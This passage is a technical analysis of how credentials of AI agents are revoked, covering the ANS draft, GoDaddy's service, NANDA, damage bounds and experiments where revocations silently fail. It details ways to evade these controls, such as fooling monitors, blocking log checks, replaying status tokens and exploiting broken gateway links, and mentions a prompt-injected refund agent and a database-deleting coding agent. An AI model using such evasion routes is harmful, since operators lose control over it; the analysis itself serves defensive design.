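Courtney and colleagues published the current ANS draft in April 2026. Internet drafts expire after six months, and this one expired on 15 October. The IETF lists it as an individual submission, not the product of a working group. GoDaddy, where Courtney works, nevertheless runs a live ANS service.

The draft's example is an "Acme Support Agent" at support.example.com, version 1.5.0. Its registration is "pending" while the authority checks that the operator controls the domain, "pending DNS" until the operator has published the right domain records, and then "active". An active registration may become "deprecated", meaning that other agents should move to a newer version. It ends as "revoked" or "expired", and both are final. The sample registration lasts seven months, from 5 March to 5 October 2026, so expiry is a much slower fallback than in NANDA.

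An ANS agent has two certificates. A public certificate authority, the kind ordinary websites use, issues the server certificate, which proves control of the domain when others connect to the agent. A private authority issues the identity certificate, which names the agent's exact version and which the agent presents when it calls others. The public authority publishes revocations through the web's existing revocation lists and status endpoints, and the private authority runs its own. A relying party that checks only the web's channels would not learn that an agent's identity certificate has been revoked.

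Every change to the agent's code requires a new version number, a new registration and a new identity certificate. The old and new versions can both be active under the same domain and server certificate, and Courtney and colleagues set no deadline for retiring the old version. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes a grace period of 24 to 72 hours, after which the system revokes the old version automatically. If the new version fixes a security hole, an operator who waits for automatic revocation leaves the vulnerable version valid for the whole grace period.

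Revoking a single version is awkward because versions share a server certificate. Suppose version 1.5.0 is faulty and 1.5.1 is sound. According to the draft, revocation invalidates the agent's certificates, but invalidating the server certificate would also break 1.5.1, so presumably only the identity certificate is invalidated. A client that checks only the server certificate would then notice no change and could not tell which version was answering.

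A revocation at the operator's request runs like this:

1. The operator sends a signed request with a reason.
2. The authority marks the registration as revoked and signs an event that records it.
3. The log seals the event, with a target of under 500 milliseconds at the median. Others can see it once the log has signed its next checkpoint, a signed summary of everything in the log so far.
4. The private certificate authority updates its revocation list and status endpoint, with a target of under five minutes.
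5. The operator deletes the agent's DNS records.

The four records in the authority's reply are the connection settings, the fingerprint of the server certificate, the pointer to the agent's metadata and the pointer to its log entry. The reply omits the sample agent's fifth record, which holds the fingerprint of its identity certificate. Even after the operator had followed the instructions exactly, a relying party that compared callers' certificates with that record would still find a match. The draft is also inconsistent about who deletes the records, since its table of DNS duties assigns that task to the authority.

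The authority can also revoke an agent without being asked, and must do so when control of the domain changes. The monitors watch the registrar's public data for a new owner, and a second operator trying to register an agent at the same address is another sign of a change. The authority repeats its domain check at every renewal and every new version. Repeated failure counts as a security event and also leads to revocation. These grounds all concern the domain rather than what the agent does.

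During an outage at the authority, ANS agents with valid certificates carry on, but no new revocation can go through the authority until it recovers. This is the opposite of an outage's effect on NANDA's short-lived credentials. The authority's uptime target of 99.9% allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year. Recovery from a mass key theft could take much longer than the revocations. The draft's capacity target is 1,000 registrations an hour, and at that rate 100,000 affected agents would need 100 hours to register again.

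### Log receipts and current status

Courtney and colleagues describe three levels of checking. At "bronze" the client validates the certificate. At "silver" it also compares the certificate with the fingerprint in DNS, and at "gold" it also consults the transparency log. The DNS comparison does little to detect revocation, because the fingerprint stays in DNS until someone deletes it, and other computers may cache it for another hour.

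The log is more informative, but a client that relies on an attached receipt can miss a revocation. For each event, the log can issue a receipt, a short proof that the event is in the log. An operator can attach the receipt for the agent's registration to its metadata, and a client can then verify it without contacting the log. The draft ranks an attached receipt as the highest signal of integrity. Yet the sample agent's receipt from 5 March would still verify after the agent's revocation on 20 March, because the revocation is a later entry and the receipt doesn't show whether later entries exist.

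The draft's most thorough verification procedure ends with a comparison against the latest log entry, which requires a live query. If the caller can't reach the log, it falls back to the certificate and the DNS fingerprint and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore get a revoked agent accepted on weaker evidence.

Developers of ANS software have filled part of this gap. *ans-types 0.1.4*, a library of shared ANS code, describes two kinds of proof in its comments. A receipt proves that an event entered the log, and a status token proves the agent's current status. The log signs the token, which contains the agent's status, the fingerprints of its valid certificates and an expiry time. In GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), an open-source version of the system, the token lasts one hour, though GoDaddy's own service may use a different lifetime. The agent fetches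 its token and sends it with its messages, as a web server does with a stapled certificate status.

*ans-verify 0.1.3*, a library for the receiving side, checks the token's signature and expiry time and looks for the agent's certificate among the fingerprints. It rejects agents marked revoked or expired and accepts those marked active, deprecated or "warning", a status the draft does not define.

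The agent-side code in *ans-verify 0.1.4* requests a new token halfway through the old one's life and verifies it before storing it. After a revocation, the new token is marked "revoked", so verification fails and the program keeps sending the old "active" token until it expires. An ordinary agent with one-hour tokens would therefore continue to pass for 30 to 60 minutes after revocation, or 45 on average if the revocation comes at a random moment. An attacker who fetches a token every few seconds would always have close to the full hour. The client's allowance for clock errors adds to these times. *ans-verify 0.1.3* caps this allowance at 24 hours, so a careless setting could extend the one-hour window to 25 hours.

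An attacker gains little by leaving the token out, because the library then normally looks up the agent's live log entry. If the lookup fails, the library refuses the agent by default, which is stricter than the draft. Developers can choose to rely on a stored answer instead, and GoDaddy's *ANS Registry Go SDK* also has an option to accept the agent without a stored answer.

The live lookup is also vulnerable because a dishonest operator can edit the DNS record on the agent's domain that gives the log's address. After a revocation, the operator could point the record to a server that always returns "active". The library lets a client list the log hosts it trusts, which prevents this, but by default it accepts any host. For a malicious operator's agent, this setting probably matters more than the token's lifetime.

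Route ANS, a resolver that looks up ANS agents for its clients, also caches each verified agent's record, for ten minutes by default. The table applies all these figures to the draft's sample agent, which was revoked at 14:00 on 20 March 2026.

| What the relying party checks | When it stops accepting the agent |
|---|---|
| The live log entry | Within seconds of 14:00, if the log meets its targets |
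| The private authority's revocation list, newly downloaded | 14:05 |
| A Route ANS resolver with default settings | About 14:10 |
| A one-hour status token that the agent supplies | 15:00, plus any clock allowance |
| The fingerprint in DNS | Up to an hour after someone deletes the record |
| The certificate's signature and dates | 5 October, if the certificate lasts as long as the registration |
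| A receipt for the registration and nothing else | Never |

The half-second target for the log applies to only one of several steps, and it benefits only relying parties that query the log at the moment of contact. An agent that receives a call is less likely to query it, because the draft requires only a certificate check on callers, although the checking library can also look up callers in the log.

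### Monitors, quorum and suppression

ANS monitors query an agent's DNS records, fetch its metadata and interface descriptions, and compare fingerprints with the registered ones. In the draft's sample finding, the DNS record for support.example.com points to "evil-card.json" on another domain instead of the agent's own metadata file. A monitor has to distinguish such a mismatch from an unreachable server, which only requires a retry.

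Monitors publish their findings in signed public feeds, with cryptographic evidence for each. The authority needs a quorum of monitors before it repeats the comparison and acts, but Courtney and colleagues do not say how many make a quorum.

The number affects the delay. Suppose $n$ independent monitors each notice a change at a random time within the draft's 24-hour target. The expected wait for the $k$-th report is

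$$E[T_{(k)}] = \frac{24k}{n+1} \text{ hours.}$$

With three monitors, this is 12 hours for a quorum of two and 18 hours if all three have to agree. With ten monitors and a quorum of two, it falls to about 4.4 hours, so a quorum adds little delay when there are many monitors. The draft does not specify who would pay for the monitors.

Suppression follows once the authority confirms the mismatch. It is the only reversible measure in the design, but the draft specifies it incompletely. The draft omits it from both the list of registration states and the list of changes that produce a log event, and sets no time limit or procedure for lifting it. The discovery services are independent businesses, so one that ignores a suppression event can go on listing the agent. The agent's certificates also stay valid, which makes suppression a poor substitute for suspension.

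An attacker who controls an agent's server could also mislead the monitors. The attacker could recognise requests from known monitors and send them the registered metadata, while sending everyone else an altered copy. The authority might well get the registered metadata too when it repeats the comparison. This attack would be harder if monitors concealed where their requests come from.

### GoDaddy's live revocation interface

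*Revocation*, the reference page for GoDaddy's service, describes a single call that revokes an active agent or cancels a pending registration. For an active agent, GoDaddy adds the certificate to a revocation list, flags the registry entry and returns the DNS records for the operator to remove. This closely matches the draft, except that GoDaddy gives no deadline for the certificate to appear on the list.

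The caller must choose one of seven reasons, none of which fits a hijacked agent with safe keys any better than the reasons for web certificates do. One is "certificate hold", which normally means a temporary suspension. But GoDaddy documents no way to lift the hold in this interface, and revocation is final under the draft, so an operator who chooses this reason expecting a pause might revoke the agent permanently.

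The list of reasons also includes "superseded", but the service rejects it because GoDaddy reserves it for its own process of retiring old versions. Even so, the sample command in GoDaddy's Go toolkit uses this reason.

A more serious problem is that the interface rejects requests to revoke deprecated agents, while the checking library accepts those agents as valid. If a company deprecates version 1.4 of its agent and a thief then steals that version's key, the company can't revoke the version through the interface, and other agents that use the library may accept the thief until the certificate expires. GoDaddy's staff may be able to step in by other means. But people are most likely to neglect the keys of old versions, so the interface ought to let operators revoke those versions.

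GoDaddy's revocation call requires either an API key or an access token with permission to change registrations, according to *Revoke an active agent or cancel a pending registration*. The account login is separate from the agent's key, so an operator whose agent key has leaked can still revoke the agent. However, a thief who steals the account's token could permanently revoke healthy agents. A customer defrauded by an agent presumably has no such token, and the call offers no way to submit a complaint.

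### The four cases under both designs

Retirement is the easiest case. In ANS, the operator requests revocation and cleans up the DNS records. If the operator has vanished, the identity certificate eventually expires, and the authority revokes the registration after the domain check fails repeatedly. NANDA has no comparable procedure. The operator can shut down the endpoint and let any short-lived credentials lapse, but the sample certification would stay valid until the end of its year. A copy of AgentFacts hosted by a third party also remains available after the agent goes offline. Raskar and colleagues count this as an advantage because auditors can still read it, but anyone else who reads it finds a validly signed description of an agent that no longer exists.

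ANS is the more complete design for dealing with a stolen key. If the thief has the identity key, the operator revokes that version of the agent, and a relying party with a current revocation list should refuse the thief about five minutes later. The operator can then register a new version with a new key under the same domain. The authority aims to process activations in a median time of under two minutes, and the agent's reputation can carry over because it belongs to the domain. If the thief has the server key instead, the operator needs the public certificate authority to revoke the server certificate, and the thief must divert the agent's traffic to use the key.

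In NANDA, someone who steals a key may be able to keep renewing its five-minute credential until the issuer blocks the key, so the short expiry limits the thief only after that. NANDA also specifies in more detail how a client checks the agent it is calling than how that agent checks the client, so it barely covers a thief who uses the key to call other agents.

Both designs are weakest against a hijacked agent whose keys are still valid. Suppose the Acme support agent reads a customer's email containing hidden instructions and starts sending refunds to an attacker. Its DNS records, metadata and certificates are unchanged, so the ANS monitors detect no mismatch. Even if someone reported the refunds, the authority would have no mismatch to confirm, so it would have no basis for suppression under the draft. Courtney and colleagues leave behaviour to a separate layer of reputation services,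 which would score agents on transactions and disputes and could update within seconds. A falling score may deter some clients, but it would not trigger any revocation.

The Acme operator might want to suspend the agent while engineers clean it up, but under the draft only monitors can start a suppression. The operator can instead revoke the version permanently and register a new one, which is little burden if activation takes two minutes. But it must be willing to revoke on weak evidence, knowing that a false alarm would also require a new registration. The quickest remedy is probably to turn off the agent's own server, which doesn't require the registry.

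In principle, NANDA handles this case better, because any issuer that learns of the hijack can change the status of the certification it issued, and status lists can record suspensions as well as revocations. Raskar and colleagues also advise clients to recalculate an agent's trust score at the start of each session. But they leave behavioural monitoring feeds to future work, so the design does not yet specify how an issuer would learn of the refunds.

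An agent that is malicious from the start can pass every check in ANS. Its operator controls the look-alike domain throughout and the published records match the log, so none of the draft's grounds for revocation or suppression applies. Courtney and colleagues plan a governance paper that will cover disputes over names, among other topics. In the meantime, they offer clients a partial defence. An operator can link its registration to a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for an organisation, and a payment agent could refuse any invoicing agent whose code is missing or wrong. The link is optional, so a client that requires it will also reject many honest agents.

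In NANDA, whether a fraudulent agent loses its certification depends on who issued it. A certificate that a fraudster issues for its own agent is worthless, and the fraudster won't revoke it. An independent issuer can withdraw its certification without the operator's consent, which protects clients that require that issuer's certification and check its revocation list. Clients that take the direct path get no protection. TessIndex, another proposed agent index, lets verifier nodes deactivate an entry. Outsiders could then remove a fraudulent agent that its operator wants to keep listed, though a client that already had the agent's address could still reach it. This also raises the question of who controls the verifiers.

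## What theory says about the delay and the damage

The length of a revocation delay is a poor measure of damage on its own, because agents act at different speeds. During a five-minute delay, an agent that places one order a day can do little harm, but one that makes 100 calls a second can make 30,000 calls. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) counts unauthorised actions instead and derives an upper limit on their number for each of four ways to withdraw a permission.

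The model comes from computer hardware, where each processor keeps copies of data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one processor changes a value, the copies in the other caches go out of date, and the hardware needs rules to stop processors from using them. Parakhin treats an agent's permission the same way. The issuer holds the original, the agent's credential is a copy made at issue, and a revocation changes the original. Until the change reaches the copy, the agent can act on a permission it no longer has.

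A hijacked agent may well ignore a notice that its permission has ended, whereas a processor has to follow the rules built into its circuits. The limits below therefore hold only if someone other than the agent enforces them.

### Four limits on unauthorised actions

Let $v$ be the agent's speed in actions per unit of time. The damage bound $D$ is the largest number of unauthorised actions the agent can take after the issuer starts to revoke its permission.

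| Strategy | How the permission ends | Bound on $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | The issuer sends a notice, which takes effect after a delay $\Delta_{\text{net}}$ | $v \cdot \Delta_{\text{net}}$ |
| Check on use | A status check takes place every $\Delta_{\text{check}}$, and the last answer counts in between | $v \cdot (\Delta_{\text{net}} + \Delta_{\text{check}})$ |
| Timed expiry | The credential runs out after its full lifetime, here called TTL | $v \cdot \text{TTL}$ |
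| Action budget | The credential runs out after $n$ actions | $n$ |

Pushed signals are a form of immediate notice, a stored status list is a form of check on use, and short-lived credentials are timed expiry. The action budget is new here. Even immediate notice leaves some damage unless it takes effect before the agent's next action. The delay $\Delta_{\text{net}}$ must also include the time until the gateways refuse the agent because, as Liu and colleagues showed, receiving a revocation does not complete it.

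Suppose an agent makes 10 calls a second with a 300-second credential, the lifetime in NANDA's design. If the agent renews just before the issuer revokes its permission, it can make 10 × 300 = 3,000 more calls. With a budget of 50 calls, it could make at most 50. The table below extends the example to a slower and a faster agent, with a two-second delay for notices and a status check every minute.

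| | One call every 5 minutes | 10 calls a second | 1,000 calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Check on use | 1 | 620 | 62,000 |
| 300-second credential | 1 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Budget of 50 actions | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The fast case matters because a thief with a stolen key doesn't have to wait for a language model and can send calls as quickly as the other side answers them. In the slow case, the budget is the worst of the four because the agent could keep using a revoked permission for more than four hours.

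Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about 10 actions a second should not hold time-limited credentials. A credential with both limits seems better still. Its bound is

$$D \le \min(n,\; v \cdot \text{TTL}),$$

which gives 1, 50 and 50 for the three agents in the table. With these settings, expiry is the tighter limit for any agent slower than one call every six seconds.

### Why the budget works at any speed

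The proof is short:

1. The issuer grants a credential for $n$ actions. When it revokes the permission, the agent has already used $k$ of them.
2. The agent can take the remaining $n - k$ actions without contacting the issuer.
3. It then needs a new credential. The issuer has recorded the revocation and refuses.
4. The number of unauthorised actions is therefore at most $n - k$, which is never more than $n$.

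Suppose the budget is 50 actions and the agent has used 20 when the issuer revokes its permission. The remaining 30 take three seconds at 10 actions a second and 0.03 seconds at 1,000. Speed changes how soon the agent runs out but not how much it can do. A rate limit instead slows the agent down but leaves its credential working.

Step 3 depends on a reliable count. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent requests renewal when its count reaches zero, but a hijacked agent could skip this request. The relying party, or a gateway that all the agent's calls pass through, therefore has to keep the count.

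A limit of 50 actions per credential is easy enough to enforce inside one company but much harder on an open network. If an agent shows the same credential to 20 relying parties and each keeps its own count, the agent can take 1,000 actions. The relying parties could share a counter, but they would have to contact whoever keeps it before every action, and with the same effort they could ask the issuer whether the credential is still valid. The issuer could instead write a separate credential for each relying party, which would limit the damage to 50 actions at each one.

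### The simulation

Parakhin tested the formulas in a simulation that runs in abstract time steps called ticks. In the main scenario, one agent synchronises sales data at 100 actions per tick, and the issuer revokes the agent's permission at the start. The agent took 500 unauthorised actions with immediate notice, 2,400 with check on use, 6,000 with timed expiry and 50 with a budget of 50 actions.

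Ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario is random. The simulation therefore checks that the program behaves like the formulas, but provides no evidence about agents in real use. The match is also less exact than Parakhin reports. The predicted 2,400 for check on use assumes a network delay of one tick, but the scenario uses five. That raises the bound to 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800, so the result is within the bound but does not confirm it exactly.

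In a second scenario, an automatic detector revokes permissions when agents start to behave oddly. A budget of 100 allowed 16 unauthorised actions on average and timed expiry allowed 2,951, a 184-fold difference. But the credentials lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation stopped after 300, so the ratio mostly depends on when the simulation ended. Check on use allowed about 11 unauthorised actions and immediate notice allowed 108, because the next check happened to come before a notice could have arrived. The ranking of the strategies depends on the settings, and only the budget limits unauthorised actions to a maximum that doesn't depend on speed or network delay.

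### What the budget costs

Each exhausted budget must be renewed with the issuer. Parakhin estimates the overhead as the time for one renewal divided by the budget, $n$. If a renewal takes one tick, the overhead is 2% for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of 10.

The load on the issuer grows by much more than these percentages. The agent with 10 calls a second would use up 50 actions in five seconds, so it would renew its credential 60 times as often as one that lasts 300 seconds. For 100,000 such agents, the issuer would handle 20,000 renewals a second instead of about 333. An outage at the issuer would also stop these agents within five seconds.

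A five-second credential would also limit this agent to 50 calls and would need just as many renewals. The budget's only advantage is that the limit still holds if the agent, or a thief with its key, speeds up. At 1,000 calls a second, a thief could make 5,000 calls with the five-second credential but only 50 with the budget.

Operators could reduce the pauses by renewing early, for instance when 10 actions are left. If the issuer revokes the permission right after the renewal, the agent can still take 60 actions instead of 50, unless the new credential cancels the old one.

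### Delegation adds the limits together

Parakhin's theorem applies to each credential separately. If an agent starts 50 sub-agents and each of the 51 has its own budget of 50 actions, together they can take 2,550 actions after a revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem with a purchase. A user authorises an agent to buy one item, the agent delegates the job to two others with a limit of one item each, and the user ends up with two items although no agent exceeded its limit.

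The proposed remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the task's limit before it acts. Checking what remains and reserving it must happen in one indivisible step, or two agents could both reserve the last action. A parent agent could also divide its own budget, for example by giving each of ten sub-agents five actions. This keeps the total within 50 without a shared record, though some sub-agents may run out while others have actions left.

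A budget has no clear advantage for slow agents in a delegation chain. In Parakhin's third scenario, a payment agent passes its permission down three levels, and each agent has a 50% chance of acting in any tick. The average number of unauthorised actions was 14.9 with immediate notice, 29.9 with timed expiry, 32.3 with a budget of 60 per credential and 35.3 with check on use. The timing helped both expiry and the budget, because the issuer revoked the permission at tick 100, when the credentials had 20 of their 120 ticks left and the agents had probably used most of their budgets.

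Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, limits the time that sub-agents can survive their parent. The parent signs a short "heartbeat" message every 10 seconds, and a sub-agent has to attach a recent one whenever it authenticates. A relying party refuses any heartbeat older than 30 seconds. When the operator stops the parent, its sub-agents lose access within

$$30 + 10 + \varepsilon \text{ seconds},$$

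where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the relying party's. The relying party needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the limit holds even if the network to the issuer is down.

In 40 seconds, 50 sub-agents making 10 calls a second each can still make 20,000 calls. With ordinary one-hour access tokens, they could make 1.8 million. The 40-second limit covers the sub-agents' own sub-agents only if the sub-agents also stop signing heartbeats when the parent does. The limit fails if a thief copies the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can keep signing heartbeats. Relying parties then have to learn of the revocation over the network.

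Lost messages cause the opposite error, in which relying parties refuse honest agents. When Deochake simulated a network that dropped a tenth of the heartbeats, relying parties wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts.

### When an agent and its descendants have stopped

Heartbeats prevent new logins, but they don't affect work that a sub-agent has already handed to another service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. A controller then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its process has exited, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

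None of the controller's three observations rules this out. The A2A and MCP standards both define cancellation as a request, which the other side may be unable to carry out in time. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that in some agent frameworks a cancelled tool call can still take effect, even within a single program.

Zhu and Wang define stopping in relation to one original grant of authority, such as a customer's permission to book freight. To show that an agent and all its descendants have stopped acting under that grant, someone has to establish that:

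1. The issuer has permanently retired the grant, so nobody can delegate or extend it any more.
2. Every service where the grant could cause a protected effect, such as a payment, has put up a "fence" and refuses later requests that rely on the grant.
3. Everything that could carry the authority forward has reached a known end. This includes sub-agents, derived credentials, queued messages, timers and reservations. An action that a service accepted before its fence went up needs a receipt.
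4. Every message that was on its way between two services when the issuer retired the grant has exactly one recorded outcome: accepted, refused or expired.

The fourth condition is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. All four conditions depend on a complete list of the services involved.

Shared workers need separate treatment. Suppose customers A and B have both authorised a remote booking agent, and A withdraws its grant. Shutting the agent down would interrupt B's work, but letting it run unchanged might allow B's bookings to keep relying on A's old grant. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a job that began under A's grant may continue only if B's grant alone covers that job, and the system must switch the job to B's grant in one step. A job that needs both grants must end.

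Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases in a local program, without any real remote services. In the central comparison, a worker process had scheduled an action before anyone intervened. The action still went through after cancellation alone, and after the issuer retired the grant but the service had no fence. With the fence in place, the service refused the action, even after a restart. Revocation through an agent registry can provide at most cancellation and retirement of the grant, and the latter only at relying parties that check the agent's status.

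### Why some answers have to be "indeterminate"

A check under this protocol has three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means all the conditions hold. "Not quiescent" means there is evidence of something still live, such as an open task, even if other evidence is missing. "Indeterminate" means nobody has found anything live but the evidence is incomplete. Waiting longer does not turn either of the last two verdicts into "quiescent".

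Zhu and Wang prove that the third verdict is unavoidable for some services. A remote service that does not list its pending work, has no fence and issues no final receipts might have nothing left to do, or it might hold a delayed instruction to make a payment in an hour. An outsider can observe no difference between the two cases, so any method of checking must give the same answer in both. If that answer is "stopped", it is wrong when the payment is pending. If the method never answers "stopped", it fails to recognise an agent that really has stopped.

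The remote service has to offer a reliable query, a fence, an expiry time or a receipt to solve this problem. Better monitoring of the agent cannot solve it, because the two worlds differ only inside the service. If even one service never offers any of these features, the verdict can stay "indeterminate" forever. This is probably common on an open network where an agent's helpers belong to strangers.

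Zhou and Zhang show how the same uncertainty arises in an ordinary purchase. An agent sends an order, the connection times out, and the user then revokes the permission. The revocation blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first order went through. They recommend that the system keep counting the item against the task's limit until the seller confirms what happened.

Shops often give each order an identifier so that a second copy of it has no effect. An agent may defeat this by changing its plan after a timeout. If it splits the order in two or tries another tool, the new requests won't have the old identifier.

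Even a "quiescent" verdict doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Payments a service accepted before its fence took effect still stand, and the agent may still be working under other grants.

### What the bounds leave out

All four of Parakhin's bounds start when the issuer begins to revoke. Adding the time before that gives

$$D_{\text{total}} \le v \cdot (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}}) + D.$$

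The first term can easily be the larger one. In an experiment in *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway offered attacking agents a fake credential and revoked any agent that used it. It caught three agents, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the credential. An agent making 10 calls a second would make 590 calls in 59 seconds, and at most 50 afterwards under a budget of 50.

The hijacked freight agent in the earlier example made 117 of its 132 false bookings before anyone decided to suspend it, and the other 15 afterwards. A budget of 50 could have allowed 50 bookings after that decision, so an operator who chose it for safety could have increased the damage.

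The bounds for notices and status checks also don't apply to a relying party that ignores both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it is invalid. Frequent expiry is the usual substitute, but it works poorly for long-running agents. The sample ANS agent, making 10 calls a second, could make about 172 million calls after its revocation to a relying party that checks only end dates.

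Counting actions also treats them all as equally harmful. Fifty price enquiries do almost no harm, while fifty payments of $10,000 cost half a million dollars. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging actions the budget allows. A limit on total value would be more useful for payments, but it would not help with stolen information, since an agent that has read 50 customer records still has them after the revocation.

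Some actions do all their damage at once. Parakhin cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database as an example of what slow revocation allows. But a deletion can take a single command, which even a budget of one command would permit. Preventing it requires a check before that command runs, while the agent's credential is still valid.

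## What experiments on agent revocation measured

Parakhin tested the limits on unauthorised actions only in simulation. In several other experiments in 2026, researchers withdrew permissions from running software and recorded which actions still went through. Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these, which examined revocations that arrive safely but still fail.

### Six stages from the issuer's record to the real effect

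An agent's tool calls often pass through gateways, each with its own copy of the agent's permissions. Liu and colleagues label their six stages C0 to C5, and different parties can observe each stage.

| Stage | What has happened | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed notice | The transmitter |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The transmitter and the receiver |
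| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | The receiver |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and issued a receipt | The gateways, and whoever collects their receipts |
| C5 | No call through any gateway has had an effect during a set period | Whoever runs the services that the agent acts on |

For a permission $e$ and an observation period $W$, they count a revocation as complete only if

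$$\text{Complete}(e, W) = C0(e) \land \bigwedge_{g \in G(e)} \big( C4(g,e) \land C5(g,e,W) \big),$$

where $G(e)$ is the set of gateways that might accept the permission. C1 to C3 are missing from the formula because they only record progress. C5 is there because a gateway can report that it refuses the agent and let a call through anyway, so the evidence has to come from the file system or database that the call would change.

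Liu and colleagues prove that evidence ending at C3 can't show that a revocation worked:

1. Suppose a monitor receives all the evidence up to C3 and nothing later.
2. In one possible world, the receiver passes the notice to all its gateways, and they refuse every call.
3. In another, the link between the receiver and one gateway is broken. That gateway still has the old permission, and one call takes effect.
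4. The monitor has the same evidence in both worlds, so it must give the same verdict. "Complete" is wrong in the second world, and any other verdict fails to recognise the success in the first.

The monitor can either collect evidence from the gateways and the services behind them or rely on an assumption, for example that gateways refuse an agent when they stop receiving updates.

### Sixteen machines and one broken link

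Liu and colleagues tested this on real software, using 16 machines in one region of Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways. The others ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), Keycloak's database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the agent's calls, and a controller that could break a link. Receiver A passed notices to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B to gateways 5 to 8.

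The experiment consisted of 30 blocks, each with a normal phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase. In every phase, the system opened a Keycloak session and logged out of it, which made Keycloak send a signed "session revoked" notice to both receivers. The program then made 225 calls that a working revocation should stop. Any call that got through created a file or added a database row, and Liu and colleagues counted these files and rows at the two services.

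In the fault phase, a firewall rule on receiver B blocked its messages to the gateways. Everything else kept working, including Keycloak's delivery to receiver B and the agent's calls to all eight gateways. Half the blocks began with the normal phase and half with the fault phase. A repeat of the whole experiment on 16 newly built machines produced the same totals.

| Phase | Calls in 30 blocks | Calls that took effect | State of the notice at receiver B |
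|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6,750 | 0 | Stored, and four gateways confirmed it |
| Fault | 6,750 | 3,360 | Stored, but no gateway confirmed it |
| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 | Stored, and four gateways confirmed it |

In every fault phase, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) took effect. Receiver B had acknowledged and stored the notice each time, so a dashboard based on C2 or C3 would have shown a successful revocation.

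The share is so exact because the layout fixed it in advance. The program assigned the 225 calls to the eight gateways in turn, so gateway 1 got 29 calls and each of the others got 28. Receiver B's four gateways got 112 in total. With the link broken, all of those calls go through and none of the other 113 do. If receiver B had served only two gateways, the share would have been 24.9%, and with seven it would have been 87.1%.

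Liu and colleagues wrote down the figure of 112 before the experiment and warn against reading 49.78% as an incident rate. The 60 identical blocks show that the failure arises between the receiver and the gateways, but not how often such links break in practice. The experiment also does not measure a delay, because the four gateways would presumably have kept accepting the agent until someone repaired the link or the permission expired.

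A smaller test showed that a second delivery route doesn't necessarily help. Keycloak can also hold a notice until a receiver asks for it, and when a receiver collected its notice this way, both gateways refused all 225 calls. But Keycloak stops holding a pushed notice for collection once a receiver has acknowledged it. To repair failures that happen after that acknowledgement, a sender has to keep the notice pending until the gateways confirm it.

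### A live agent and other software

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent may respond to a refusal by retrying, switching tools or giving up. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks done through MCP tools. The agent used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and worked on ten tasks with files and databases. The system revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call finished but before the agent saw the result. The revocation reached the gateways in 20 runs and stopped at the receiver in another 20.

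After complete revocation, the agent made 31 further calls in 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways refused them all, and no files or databases changed. After incomplete revocation, it made 344 further calls in 18 runs. All of them got through, causing 145 changes to files and databases.

The agent made about two more calls per run when the gateways refused it and about 19 when they didn't, so refusals also led it to give up. An agent under an attacker's control might be more persistent. The model was also weak by late-2026 standards. It completed only 4 of 60 tasks, although it had little chance of succeeding in the 20 runs where the gateways cut it off. A more capable agent could probably do more damage with the same leftover access.

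Liu and colleagues replaced their own gateways with two copies of Open Policy Agent, a separately developed program that decides whether to allow requests, to check that the fault was not specific to their gateways. One copy guarded the files and the other the database, and they used a tool called Toxiproxy to cut the update path to the copy guarding the files. All 112 file calls took effect, while the other copy refused all 113 database calls. The test ran on a single machine, but it makes it unlikely that a flaw in the original gateway code caused the fault.

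The full C0–C5 check also did better than simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave seven false positives, treating C4 as completion gave five, and the full check gave none. Liu and colleagues wrote these cases to test their own monitor, so the results show that the program follows its definition but don't measure how often each rule would fail in use.

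### Two hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues also expected that pushing notices and adding an independent repair route would outperform other delivery methods without sending too many messages. Before comparing ten methods in a model with 1,000 gateways, they set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway. The results depended on how many gateways had their notices withheld.

| Notices withheld from | Method | Calls accepted after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway |
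|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of gateways | Push and repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% of gateways | Polling a signed log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% of gateways | Push and repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% of gateways | Polling a signed log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

At 50%, push and repair went over the limit, so the hypothesis failed. That result depends on where the limit was set. An operator who could handle three or four more messages per gateway would surely prefer 1.7 wrongly accepted calls to 50.5.

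The other hypothesis was that concentrating effort on the riskiest cases, instead of spreading it evenly, would improve two measures of harm by at least 30%. In 204 runs of MCPMark tasks, the estimates for both measures were slightly worse than when effort was spread evenly. The runs gave no evidence for the hypothesis, but they don't refute it, because the uncertainty on the main measure was large enough to include a benefit.

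### A broker that polls every five seconds

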